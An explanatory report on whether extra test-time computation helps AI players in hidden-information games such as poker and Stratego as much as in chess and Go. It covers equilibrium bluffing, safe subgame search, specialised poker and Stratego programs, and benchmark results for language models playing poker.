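# Do reasoning gains carry over from perfect-information games to games with hidden information?

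## What changes for a player when information is hidden

In a game with perfect information, such as chess, Go or draughts, every player sees the whole state of the game and all past moves. In a game with hidden information (technically, "imperfect information"), at least one player cannot see something that matters, such as the other side's cards in poker, the ranks of the enemy pieces in Stratego, the unexplored part of the map in StarCraft, or the lowest price a seller would take. John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, thought his theory was about games with hidden information. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a poker program, opens with his remark that real life "consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception".

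AI systems have become much stronger at chess, Go, mathematics and programming by computing for longer before they move or answer. It is less clear that extra computation helps a player as much when cards are hidden. Hidden cards change the problem a player has to solve. The size of the game is not the obstacle, since Moravčík and colleagues count more than 10^160 decision points in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player poker game that most of the research uses, and about 10^170 in Go.

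### Basic terms

A strategy is a complete plan for what a player does at every point they might reach, with every hand they might hold there. A mixed strategy leaves some of those choices to chance, with set probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" is a strategy, and playing each move at random a third of the time is a mixed strategy. The best response to a strategy is the one that earns the most against it, so "always paper" is the best response to "always rock". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with equal probability.

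Much of the theory concerns two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as the payoff in equilibrium minus the payoff against a best response. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 point a round, since equilibrium play averages 0 and paper beats rock every time. The opponent in this definition knows the player's strategy perfectly, though not the player's cards, and aims only to exploit that strategy.

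A range is the set of hands a player could hold at some point in the game, with a probability for each. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, computes one for Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards (jack, queen, king) in which each of two players gets one. Suppose the first player always checks (declines to bet) with a jack or queen, and checks two-thirds of the time with a king. Before any action, each card has a probability of one third. After a check, the cards have weights of 1, 1 and 2/3, so the range is 37.5% jack, 37.5% queen and 25% king, before the second player allows for her own card. Calculating this range requires knowing what the first player would have done with all three cards, including the two he does not hold.

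### Thinking at the moment of play

Test-time reasoning is computation that a system does after training, when it has to make a decision. Game programs do it by search. In an AlphaZero-type program, a neural network first assigns a probability to each move and estimates who is winning. The program then tries out sequences of moves and replies, and corrects those estimates based on what it finds. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the example of a move that wins a pawn. The network rates the move highly, but the search finds a dangerous reply, so the program lowers the rating and spends more of its search on a safer move.

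Language models mostly reason at test time by writing out their working before they answer, and a thinking budget (also called reasoning effort) controls how much they write. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), 44 language models played chess against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Models trained to reason in writing won an average of 45.4% of their games, compared with 0.7% for the other models.

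Search during play worked so well in chess and Go because a position in these games has one value under best play, and everything that determines that value is on the board. A program can therefore spend all its computation on the current position. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that computation during play can substitute for computation during training in the board game Hex, and suggested that this is because training has to improve play across all positions, while a search has to improve it in only one. As late as 2020, no Go program had reached superhuman strength without search, according to *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020).

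### One bet, worked in full

One of the smallest games in which hidden information matters has two players, a bettor and a caller, and a pot of 1. The bettor draws a card that is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser. Both players know these odds, but only the bettor sees the card. He can check, and the better hand takes the pot, or he can bet exactly 1. If he bets, the caller can fold and lose the pot, or call by putting in 1 herself, and then the better hand takes everything. Ferguson and Ferguson solve this game for any pot, any bet and any share of winning cards in *The Endgame in Poker*, but the case with these numbers takes only a few lines to solve.

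Winnings are counted from the moment the card is dealt, when the pot belongs to neither player. A bettor with a winning card should always bet, because he gets 1 if the caller folds, the same as from checking, and 2 if she calls.

With a loser, checking brings 0. A bet with a loser is a bluff: it brings 1 if the caller folds and costs 1 if she calls. Let c be the share of bets that she calls. The bluff is then worth

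(1 − c) × 1 − c × 1 = 1 − 2c.

If the opponent calls less than half the time, a bluff has a positive expected value, so the player should bluff with every losing hand. If the opponent calls more than half the time, the player should never bluff.

The caller's best choice depends on b, the share of losers that the bettor bets. Winners and losers are equally common, so she meets an average of b bluffs for every winner he bets. Calling a bluff earns her 2 (the pot and his bet), and calling a winner costs her 1. Calling is therefore worth 2b − 1 to her per winner, and folding is worth 0. She should always fold if he bluffs with less than half his losers and always call if he bluffs with more than half.

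No pair of always-or-never strategies is stable. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller should always fold, but if she always folds, he should always bluff. If he always bluffs, she should always call, and if she always calls, he should never bluff. The strategies are stable only when each player leaves the other indifferent. This happens when he bets every winner and half his losers (b = 1/2), and she calls half the time (c = 1/2). His winners then earn 1.5 on average (1 when she folds, 2 when she calls), his losers earn 0 on average, and the game is worth 0.75 of the pot to him.

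If he never bluffs, he gets only 0.5, because a caller who knows this folds to every bet. The table gives his average earnings for other bluffing rates, each against the caller's best response.

| Share of losers he bets | Caller's best response | Bettor earns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always fold | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | always fold | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 1/2 | folding and calling are equal | 0.75 | 0 |
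| 3/4 | always call | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 1 | always call | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In equilibrium, bluffs earn nothing on average. Bluffing is profitable only because the opponent then has to call half the time, which earns the player more on winning hands.

Suppose the bettor holds a losing hand and the opponent calls half the time. Checking is worth 0, and betting is worth 1 − 2 × 1/2, which is also 0. However long he analyzes this hand, the two options remain equal. Yet how often he bluffs determines whether an opponent who notices can hold him to 0.5 or must concede 0.75. He can't work out the right frequency from this hand alone, because it depends on the winning hands he would also have bet, which make calling risky.

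How often a player should bluff with a losing hand depends on how often he is dealt a winning one, even if the pot and the bet stay the same. If winning hands come up a quarter of the time instead of half, the formula in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* has him bluff with one losing hand in six. If they come up two thirds of the time or more, Ferguson and Ferguson show that he should bluff with every losing hand. In *Game Theory for Humans*, a set of lecture slides that teaches a version of this game to poker players, Hawrilenko tells them to maximise the value of their entire set of hands, not of the hand they are playing.

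Reasoning carefully about only the hand a player holds can even make his play worse. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) describes a poker player with two kings who reasons only about situations in which he holds two kings. When he works out how his opponent will reply, he is in effect assuming that she knows his cards. Similarly, a bettor in the one-bet game who considers only the case in which he holds a losing hand will correctly conclude that a caller who knows this always calls. He therefore never bluffs, which puts him in the top row of the table.

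### Why a chess position is different

A chess player can solve a position printed in a newspaper because the best move doesn't depend on what she would have done in another game or earlier in this one. Brown and colleagues state that in a two-player zero-sum game with perfect information, every state has a unique value for each player, but when information is hidden, the value of an action may depend on the probability of choosing it. For example, against an opponent who adjusts, a bluff is worth 1 if the player makes it rarely and −1 if he always makes it.

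One example is rock-paper-scissors with double stakes whenever someone plays scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. All three choices then have an expected value of exactly 0, so a chess-style search can't work out from those values how often to play each one.

A player's best strategy can also depend on parts of the game that play never reached, as in Brown and Sandholm's Coin Toss game. A coin lands and only player 1 sees it. She can sell it, or she can let player 2 guess the side, in which case she loses a dollar if he is right and wins a dollar if he is wrong. Selling earns her 50 cents on average if the coin shows heads and costs her 50 cents on average if it shows tails. Player 2's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. If the two sale values were swapped, he should guess heads three quarters of the time, even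 though he guesses only when she hasn't sold the coin and the payoffs for guessing are the same.

In a perfect-information game, each state has a value. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that when information is hidden, values depend on both the public state (what all players can see) and each player's range (the probabilities of the private information that player might hold). Poker programs that search during play therefore have to keep track of these ranges.

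### Four difficulties under one name

The term "hidden information" covers at least four difficulties. A game can have some without the others, and there is no reason to expect extra thinking to help equally with all of them.

A player may be unable to see part of the game's state. Garrido-Merchán gives a minimal example with no opponent, in which an agent scores 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed. An agent that sees the coin averages 1, while one that doesn't averages 0.5 no matter how it guesses or how much it computes. Most real cases do leave clues, and thinking then helps, because working out a hidden fact from evidence is ordinary reasoning, like a doctor's or a mechanic's. Gains from chess and mathematics seem most likely to carry over to these cases, if they carry over at all.

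Hidden information also makes an opponent who adapts more dangerous. A sound chess move stays sound even if the opponent has studied the player's every habit, but in poker those habits reveal information the opponent can use. Garrido-Merchán illustrates the difference with regret matching, a simple learning rule that favours the actions a player would have done better to choose earlier. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the rule puts 99.93% of its weight on paper, averaged over a thousand rounds. When two copies of the rule play each other, both keep shifting between rock, paper and scissors, and only their long-run averages come close to a third for each choice. Opponent modelling, which means inferring how a particular opponent plays and adjusting to it, helps against an opponent whose play is fixed but can be exploited by one who adapts.

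Hidden information can also require a player to randomise, even in a game without cards. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version of Matching Pennies in which two players each secretly pick heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 if both pick heads, 2 if both pick tails and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, each player picks heads two thirds of the time. Even if player 1 knows this about her opponent for certain, she cannot use that knowledge to choose between heads and tails, because both earn her 2/3 on average (2/3 × 1 for heads and 1/3 × 2 for tails). But if she always picks heads, an opponent who notices will pick tails and leave her with nothing. A chess player never needs to randomise, because there is always some move she can safely play with certainty.

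The last change is that what other players say may be false. Suppose a second person sees the coin and tells the guesser how it fell. If she is his partner, her report raises his average from 0.5 to 1. If she profits when he guesses wrong, he should ignore it. In negotiation and diplomacy, the players' interests partly overlap, so a listener has to judge whether a given message concerns a shared interest or a conflicting one. Poker programs rarely face this problem because a bluff represents strength without asserting anything, whereas a Werewolf player who claims to be an innocent villager may be lying.

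Researchers use games that combine these difficulties in different amounts, so a result from one game is a guide to another only to the extent that the two share difficulties. Poker has unseen cards, opponents who adapt and a strong need to randomise, but almost no talk. In Diplomacy, everyone can see the board, but players hide their intentions, which they discuss at length and often dishonestly. Werewolf consists of secret roles and conversation, with little to calculate.

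### Three kinds of evidence

Do reasoning gains "carry over"? Studies approach the question in three ways, and a yes from one is compatible with a no from another.

The most direct test is to vary only how much computation one player uses. Braun did this for a chess network at five search budgets. The results are on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| Searches per move | Elo |
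|---|---|
| none | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The network is the same in every row, so the gain must come from the search. The first hundred searches add about 800 points, but the last tenfold increase adds only 137. Language models allow the same comparison. When Kolasani and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to medium, its blunders fell from 11.2% of moves to 4.2%.

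This kind of comparison can show that extra thinking caused a gain, but not what the thinking improved. Among the models that Kolasani and colleagues tested, those without written reasoning lost 71.9% of their games through failures to follow instructions, such as repeated invalid moves, against 24.4% for the reasoning models. Some of the benefit of thinking may therefore be fewer games lost this way, which would help in any game, whether or not it has hidden information. The choice of opponent also matters, because a player can do better against a particular opponent by adopting a strategy that is easier to beat. In the one-bet game, a bettor who thinks hard about a timid opponent who calls only 40% of bets will bluff with every losing hand. He earns 0.8 instead of 0.75, but his exploitability rises from 0 to 0.25.

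Other studies rank the same set of models in several games and look at whether the rankings agree. If the best chess models are also the best poker models, then whatever makes a model strong at chess goes along with strength at poker. That may not be reasoning, since newer and larger models tend to be better at most things. Even a long poker match also involves so much luck that a weak correlation between two rankings may be noise. Rankings also don't measure how well the models play. Moravčík and colleagues report on four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including top programs from 2016. A test that only approximates a best response could beat each of them by more than 300 bb/100, that is, 300 big blinds (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hundred hands, which is more than four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

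A match against a strong reference opponent measures how well a model plays. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had language models play 32 games each against eight chess engines. At high reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2,201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 2,071, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2,730. Without a run at low effort, we cannot tell how much of the models' strength comes from reasoning.

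When information is hidden, even a strong reference opponent can fail to expose a player's errors. A good chess engine punishes bad moves, but an equilibrium poker player does not punish a wrong bluffing frequency. Against an equilibrium caller, who calls exactly half the time, a bettor who never bluffs earns 0.75 a hand, and so does one who bluffs with every losing hand. A million hands against this caller would not distinguish the two bettors from each other or from an equilibrium player, though a best response would take 0.25 a hand from either. Garrido-Merchán therefore judges an agent by its result against a best response rather than against its training partner. In Kuhn poker, where the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand in equilibrium, a short program can compute that result exactly. In full-sized poker, researchers usually have to settle for a lower bound on exploitability.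 Nobody can compute an equilibrium for StarCraft or Diplomacy, so the reference is the strongest humans or programs available.

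## Specialised poker and Stratego programs that search during play

Until about 2016, the best poker programs worked out a complete strategy in advance and looked up each move as they played. One of them, Claudico from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four professionals in 2015 and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Less than two years later Libratus, from the same university, searched during play and beat four top specialists by 14.7 bb/100. Its search had to work differently from a chess program's, because a chess-style search can make a player with hidden cards easier to beat.

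### Computing a strategy from regrets

Most of the poker programs rely on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a program improves its strategy by playing against itself. CFR applies regret matching, the learning rule from the rock-paper-scissors example, at every decision point and separately for each hand. After each round of self-play, the program calculates each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the current strategy did. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their total regret over all rounds so far, ignoring actions whose total is negative.

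In the one-bet game, suppose the caller initially calls a quarter of bets and the bettor bluffs with half his losing hands. A bluff is worth 1 − 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 and a check is worth 0, so his strategy earns 0.25 with a losing hand. His regret is therefore 0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking, so in the next round he bluffs with every losing hand. The caller then does better by calling, and as she calls more often, bluffing starts to lose money and he cuts back. As in rock-paper-scissors, only the players' average strategies over all rounds approach the equilibrium.

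"Counterfactual" means that the program weights each decision point by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would lead to it if the player were trying to reach it. The program therefore also learns what to do in situations that its current strategy avoids.

In 2015, researchers essentially solved the full game of limit hold'em, in which bets have a fixed size. No-limit hold'em is too big for that, so programmers instead solved an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. Moravčík and colleagues describe this as reducing 10^160 situations to about 10^14. The solution to the smaller game is called a blueprint.

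A blueprint contains no response to bet sizes left out of its abstraction, so older programs responded as if the opponent had made a similar bet that was included. Brown and Sandholm tested this approach in a shortened form of hold'em, using a blueprint that lacked bets of three quarters of the pot. The program was exploitable for 146.5 bb/100 when it translated those bets into similar ones, and for 11.9 bb/100 when it instead solved the rest of the hand afresh after each one.

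### How search goes wrong in Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm use their Coin Toss game to explain why solving the rest of the hand afresh is harder than it sounds. As before, player 1 can sell the coin, which earns her 50 cents if it landed heads and loses her 50 cents if it landed tails, or let player 2 guess how it landed, with a dollar at stake. In this version player 2 can also forfeit, which costs him a dollar.

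Suppose that in the blueprint, player 1 offers the guess three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits. Player 1 can exploit player 2's strategy by always selling when the coin lands heads and always offering the guess when it lands tails. She then earns an average of 50 cents a round, whereas equilibrium play by player 2 would hold her average to zero.

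Player 2 now tries to improve on the blueprint by searching from the current position, as a chess program would. He can't see the coin, but he can work out the odds from the blueprint. The chance of heads, given that she has let him guess, is

3/4 ÷ (3/4 + 1/2) = 60%.

At those odds, player 2's best play is to guess heads every time, and more computation won't change that. But if player 1 knows he always guesses heads, she sells every head for 50 cents and wins a dollar on every tail. She averages 75 cents, so the search has left him worse off than the bad blueprint did.

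The 60% depends on player 1's strategy, which she can change, but he treated it as a fact about the coin. Brown and Sandholm call this kind of search "unsafe".

More accurate estimates of the opponent's move probabilities don't remove the problem. Brown and colleagues consider a version of rock-paper-scissors with double stakes on scissors, in which the second player estimates that the first plays rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%. These figures almost exactly match the equilibrium, yet a search based on them can recommend paper every time. An opponent who expects that will play scissors and win two points a round.

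### The gadget game

The remedy is to search a slightly modified game, called a gadget game, which gives the opponent an extra choice. In Coin Toss, player 1 looks at the coin and then either continues to the guess or leaves with a fixed payment. The payment equals what she could have earned by continuing against the blueprint, which is 0 with heads and 50 cents with tails. Heads and tails are equally likely at the start, because the gadget game is built without any assumption about how often she would have offered the guess with each.

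If player 2 always guesses heads in this game, player 1 leaves with heads and goes on with tails. To do well, player 2 must hold her to at most 0 with heads and at most 50 cents with tails. If he guesses heads with probability h and never forfeits, going on is worth 1 − 2h to her with heads and 2h − 1 with tails, so any h from 1/2 to 3/4 meets both limits. None of these strategies lets her earn more in Coin Toss than she could against the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm explain that, in general, a strategy that solves such a gadget game is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

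A search can meet that guarantee without improving on the blueprint, because the blueprint, including its forfeits, also solves the gadget game. The equilibrium strategy, h = 1/4, does not solve it, because the payments leave out what player 1 could have earned by selling the coin when it landed heads. If the payments were instead her equilibrium values, 50 cents with heads and minus 50 cents with tails, h would have to be exactly 1/4.

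A program doesn't know the equilibrium values, but it can estimate them, and even a poor blueprint may give good estimates. In one test, Brown and Sandholm used an abstraction only 0.02% the size of the full game to estimate the second player's equilibrium winnings at 3.5 bb/100, when the true figure was 3.7. Using estimated payments loses the strict guarantee, but it worked much better in most of the tests.

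The table gives exploitability in bb/100 for a larger version of the shortened hold'em game. A "bucket" is a group of hands that the blueprint treats as the same, so more buckets mean a finer blueprint. The last column is for the best-performing gadget method with estimated payments.

| Buckets | No search | Unsafe search | Gadget game, guaranteed | Gadget game, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28.4 | 6.6 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
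| 2,000 | 16.5 | 3.8 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| 30,000 | 4.1 | 39.7 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Unsafe search did better than the guaranteed method with the two coarser blueprints, but with the finest one it made the program almost ten times as exploitable as it was without search.

### From DeepStack to ReBeL

DeepStack, by Moravčík and colleagues, re-solves the next part of the hand from the current public state whenever it has to act, without using a blueprint. It discards each solution after the move, but stores its own range and a list of values, one for each hand the opponent might hold. These values serve the same purpose as the payoffs in a gadget game. DeepStack searches only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the remaining play. The network takes both players' ranges as input and returns a value for every hand they could hold. Each solve takes less than five seconds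 on one graphics card.

In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won by 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider 5 a sizeable margin. Only 11 of the players finished the agreed 3,000 hands. Against those 11, DeepStack won by 39.4 big blinds per 100 hands after a correction for luck, and its lead over ten of them was statistically significant. The opposition probably explains part of the margin, since players only had to describe themselves as professionals and only the top three won prizes.

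The exploitability test is stronger evidence. Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack against the same approximate best response that had beaten older programs by more than 300 big blinds per 100 hands. This opponent lost to DeepStack by more than 35 big blinds per 100 hands, though a better one might still find a weakness.

In January 2017, Libratus faced stronger opponents, four specialists in the two-player game who played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days for a share of $200,000. Libratus followed a blueprint early in the hand and began searching at the third of the four betting rounds. The improvement of about 24 bb/100 over Claudico may not be due entirely to search, because Libratus also had a new algorithm for computing its blueprint.

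Pluribus extended search to six-player poker, and Brown and Sandholm describe it as stronger than top professionals in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Fortune (2019) lists Darren Elias, a four-time World Poker Tour champion, among the players it beat. Libratus had always searched to the end of the hand, whereas Pluribus searched only a few moves ahead and modelled each player as choosing among several ready-made strategies for the rest. Training it cost less than $150, and it ran on 28 processor cores. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects its user against every opponent, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength comes from its results in play.

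ReBeL (Brown and colleagues, 2020) came closest to the method used in chess and Go. It converts a card game into a strategically identical game of perfect information, in which a referee can see the players' cards but the players can't. On each turn, a player announces how often she would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee draws an action from the probabilities for the card she really has. Everyone hears the announcements and can calculate both players' ranges, so neither player knows anything relevant that the other doesn't.

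ReBeL learns and searches in this converted game. In a game like chess, which needs no conversion, it becomes an algorithm much like AlphaZero. In poker it beat Dong Kim, who had done best of the four specialists against Libratus, by 16.5 bb/100 over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 6.9. It never took more than five seconds to make a decision.

The method from chess therefore does carry over, but a position in the converted game also has to include a probability for every hand that each player might hold. This is manageable in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 possible hands, but Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of the pieces.

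### Is search worth a model 100,000 times larger?

Noam Brown, who worked on Libratus, Pluribus and ReBeL, often compares the value of search with the value of a bigger model. In *Strategic Games*, a recorded lecture for Stanford CS25, he recalls that letting a poker program search before acting brought it about seven times closer to equilibrium. Without search, he says, he would have had to scale up the model about 100,000 times to get the same improvement. In the slides for a later lecture in *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), he credits the graph of this result to his 2017 paper with Sandholm and describes the game as "medium-sized" poker.

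The "model" in this comparison is a blueprint, and its size is the number of buckets. The graph plots exploitability against the number of buckets, with and without search, and neither axis shows time. Nobody built the larger model. Brown got the factor of 100,000 by extrapolating the line for programs without search.

The figures in the 2017 paper that best fit Brown's description are for turn hold'em, a shortened game with three betting rounds. Without search, going from 200 buckets to 20,000 cut exploitability from 68.5 to 34.6 bb/100, which matches his remark that a hundredfold increase roughly halves it. With search, 200 buckets brought it down to 11.3 bb/100. If every further hundredfold increase halved exploitability, a program without search would need around 150,000 times as many buckets as the one with search to reach the same level.

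The factor is much smaller in the paper's other games. In the table above, a program with 200 buckets and search has an exploitability of 4.9, and one with 30,000 buckets and no search has 4.1, so 150 times as many buckets more than made up for the lack of search. Search was very valuable in all the games tested, but the factor of 100,000 applies only to one of them and to a crude way of storing a strategy.

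Brown makes a similar estimate for Go. AlphaGo Zero drops from about 5,200 Elo to about 3,000 without search, and by his rule of thumb, doubling the model and its training adds 120 points. Closing a 2,000-point gap would then take about 17 doublings, again a factor of roughly 100,000.

### Stratego, with search switched on and off

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. DeepMind's program DeepNash (2022) learned the game by playing against itself. It did not search because, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), its developers could not make search work with so many possibilities. DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games, but against a weak field. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked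 players who faced it beat it.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a Stratego program that searches during play. It first played 163 million games against itself to train one network that arranges the pieces and another that moves them. Its designers then used games between the finished versions to train a belief network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. The pieces' true identities were available for this training because the program had played both sides.

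Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to sample plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, which spares it from considering all 10^33 arrangements. For each candidate move, it plays the game on from those arrangements, using its own network to choose moves for both sides, and estimates who is winning after 40 moves. It then raises the probabilities of the candidates that did well, within limits, and draws its move at random from the adjusted probabilities. The whole process takes about 1.3 seconds.

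Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player in history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. This made the match a better test of exploitability than most matches against humans, though a far weaker one than play against a true best response.

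Sokota and colleagues also measured the program's strength with parts of the search changed or removed.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Search as used against Niemeijer | 2,218 |
| Fewer and shorter playouts | 2,169 |
| Search without the trained belief network | 2,148 |
| Search with no limit on departing from the move network | 1,733 |

Search added 123 points in Stratego, which means an expected score of about 67% against the version without it. Braun's chess network gained about 800 points from its first hundred searches. The two scales aren't really comparable, since good Stratego players randomise and so even weak opponents win some games, but the gain from search looks much smaller in Stratego.

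The last row shows the danger from Coin Toss in a full-sized game. Ataraxos lost 362 points when its search could move any distance from its original strategy. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search learned to exploit quirks of the program's own network, which played the opponent in every playout, and that what it learned failed against other opponents. More search made Ataraxos stronger only when the search had to stay close to the strategy learned in training.

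The team also had Niemeijer play Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, against Ataraxos with and without search. Without search, Ataraxos won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3. With search, it won 31, lost 14 and drew 5, even though Niemeijer had by then played 50 games against a similar opponent. With only 50 games in each series, the difference could be luck. In a larger test in the Chinese card game dou dizhu, the version with search beat the version without it by nine times the standard error. That test covered 10,000 deals, each played from both sides, and leaves little doubt that search helped.

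Still, the Barrage network without search beat three of the world's top four players, so self-play training evidently supplied most of the strength. Training had also become far cheaper. It cost under $8,000 for Ataraxos, against an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. Self-play training has also worked well in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with a partly hidden map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network by plain self-play for seven days on four graphics cards, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

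### Learned rules and longer searches

Ataraxos needs an exact simulator of Stratego to play out its candidate moves. LAMIR, by Kubíček and Lisý, instead learns a model of the game from records of play and searches with that. At some decisions in its test games, more than 10^18 hidden states are possible, so LAMIR also learns to sort the situations each player might be in into a small number of groups, then runs CFR on the groups. With this search, it won up to 80% of games against the same kind of trained agent playing without search. The method works only for games without chance events, which rules out poker, and the training records must include what both players could see.

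Ataraxos's search also adjusts the strategy only once, so extra time can improve it only so far. In their August 2026 work on test-time reinforcement learning, Kubicek and colleagues let the program keep training its network during the game, starting from the current position. Building a gadget game explicitly would be impossible in a large game, so a small temporary network makes the opponent's choice between continuing and leaving, and a second model generates hidden states to start from. The program discards the changes after each game because changes that improved play in one position had worsened it in others.

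In Battleship, a player using this kind of reasoning won over 80% of games against an opponent without it. The opponent received the same amount of extra computing time at every decision, but used it for further training from the start of the game. The winning player's advantage therefore came from spending its computation on the current position. Search has the same advantage in Hex or chess, but in Battleship the ships are hidden.

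Results were more mixed in small games, where Kubicek and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly. Weak starting strategies improved a great deal, but in Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker, and in the bidding game Goofspiel, the gadget method made the strongest starting strategies slightly more exploitable. The likely reasons are noise in the estimates and too little time for the search to settle. In the large games, a supposedly unsafe search often won by more than the gadget method, but head-to-head wins don't measure whether it also became easier to exploit.

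### What a language model has to supply for itself

Ataraxos has a simulator that applies the rules without error, at millions of moves a second. A general language model that plays these games by writing out its reasoning has no such simulator, so it has to remember the rules and work out the consequences of each move in words. Even LAMIR, which starts without the rules, learns them from many complete games before it plays.

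The poker programs also represent ranges explicitly. DeepStack computes what it would do with every hand it could hold, then acts on the one it has. A language model would naturally reason about a poker decision from its actual cards, which is the error Kubíček and Lisý illustrate with the two kings. To avoid it, the model would have to consider its other possible hands, choose a bluffing frequency that fits all of them, and bluff randomly at that frequency.

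Self-play matters to the search as well as to the strategy it starts from. Ataraxos learned from games against itself to estimate what the hidden pieces are and who is winning. A language model without such training has to base both estimates on its training text. Some systems use a specialised component instead. A language model can call a poker solver, and Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, combines a language model with a planner.

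## Language models playing poker

In March 2026, the best language model in a test against a strong poker program lost by 16 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). GPT-4 had lost to the same program by 136 bb/100. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), each model played 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, which belongs to a company that makes poker training software. "GTO" stands for "game theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play. The program learned by playing against itself and, like DeepStack, works out its strategy during the hand. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the last winner of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands.

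The models received a written description of each hand and replied with an action and a one- or two-sentence explanation. They had no calculator or other tools. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds.

### Taking the luck out

At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 won 29 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) over 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. But the model had been lucky, and after adjusting for this, Provost and colleagues report a loss of 17.8 bb/100. They measured the luck with AIVAT, a method that uses their exact knowledge of how GTO Wizard AI chooses its actions.

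AIVAT first averages the result over every hand the program could have held, rather than using only its actual cards. It gives more weight to hands that the program would have been more likely to play as it did. This is possible because the model never saw the program's cards, so it would have acted the same way against any of them.

AIVAT then subtracts the luck in the deal and in the program's random choices. After each of these events, it compares the model's estimated prospects with the average over everything that could have happened at that point. In the one-bet game, suppose the bettor gets a winning card, bets, and wins 2 when an equilibrium caller calls. A winning card is worth 1.5 to him and an unknown card 0.75, so the deal gave him 0.75 more than average. The call then raised his result from 1.5 to 2, a gain of another 0.5. Subtracting both gains from 2 leaves 0.75, the value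 of the game. If he plays well, every other hand also comes to 0.75, so one hand would be enough to measure his play.

In full-sized poker the estimates are only approximate. AIVAT uses the true probabilities of the cards and of the program's actions, so its corrections average zero. Poor estimates therefore leave more noise in the result but don't favour either player. *AIVAT* (2016), which introduced the method, reports that it cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a test needs about a tenth as many hands.

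GPT-5.4 won 29.05 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), but averaging over the program's possible hands reduced this to 5.52. Subtracting another 9.59 for good cards and 13.77 for choices by the program that happened to favor GPT-5.4 leaves a loss of 17.84 bb/100.

### What the thinking added

The table shows some of the results. The costs are for all 5,000 hands.

| Player | Result (bb/100) | Standard error | Cost |
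|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high effort | −16.0 | 3.0 | $1,041 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | −17.8 | 3.7 | $1,915 |
| GPT-5.3, high effort | −18.2 | 3.9 | $288 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | $323 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | $72 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | not given |
| Grok 4, high effort | −60.0 | 7.7 | $612 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 | $34 |
| Program that folds whenever it can | −64.6 | 1.7 | none |
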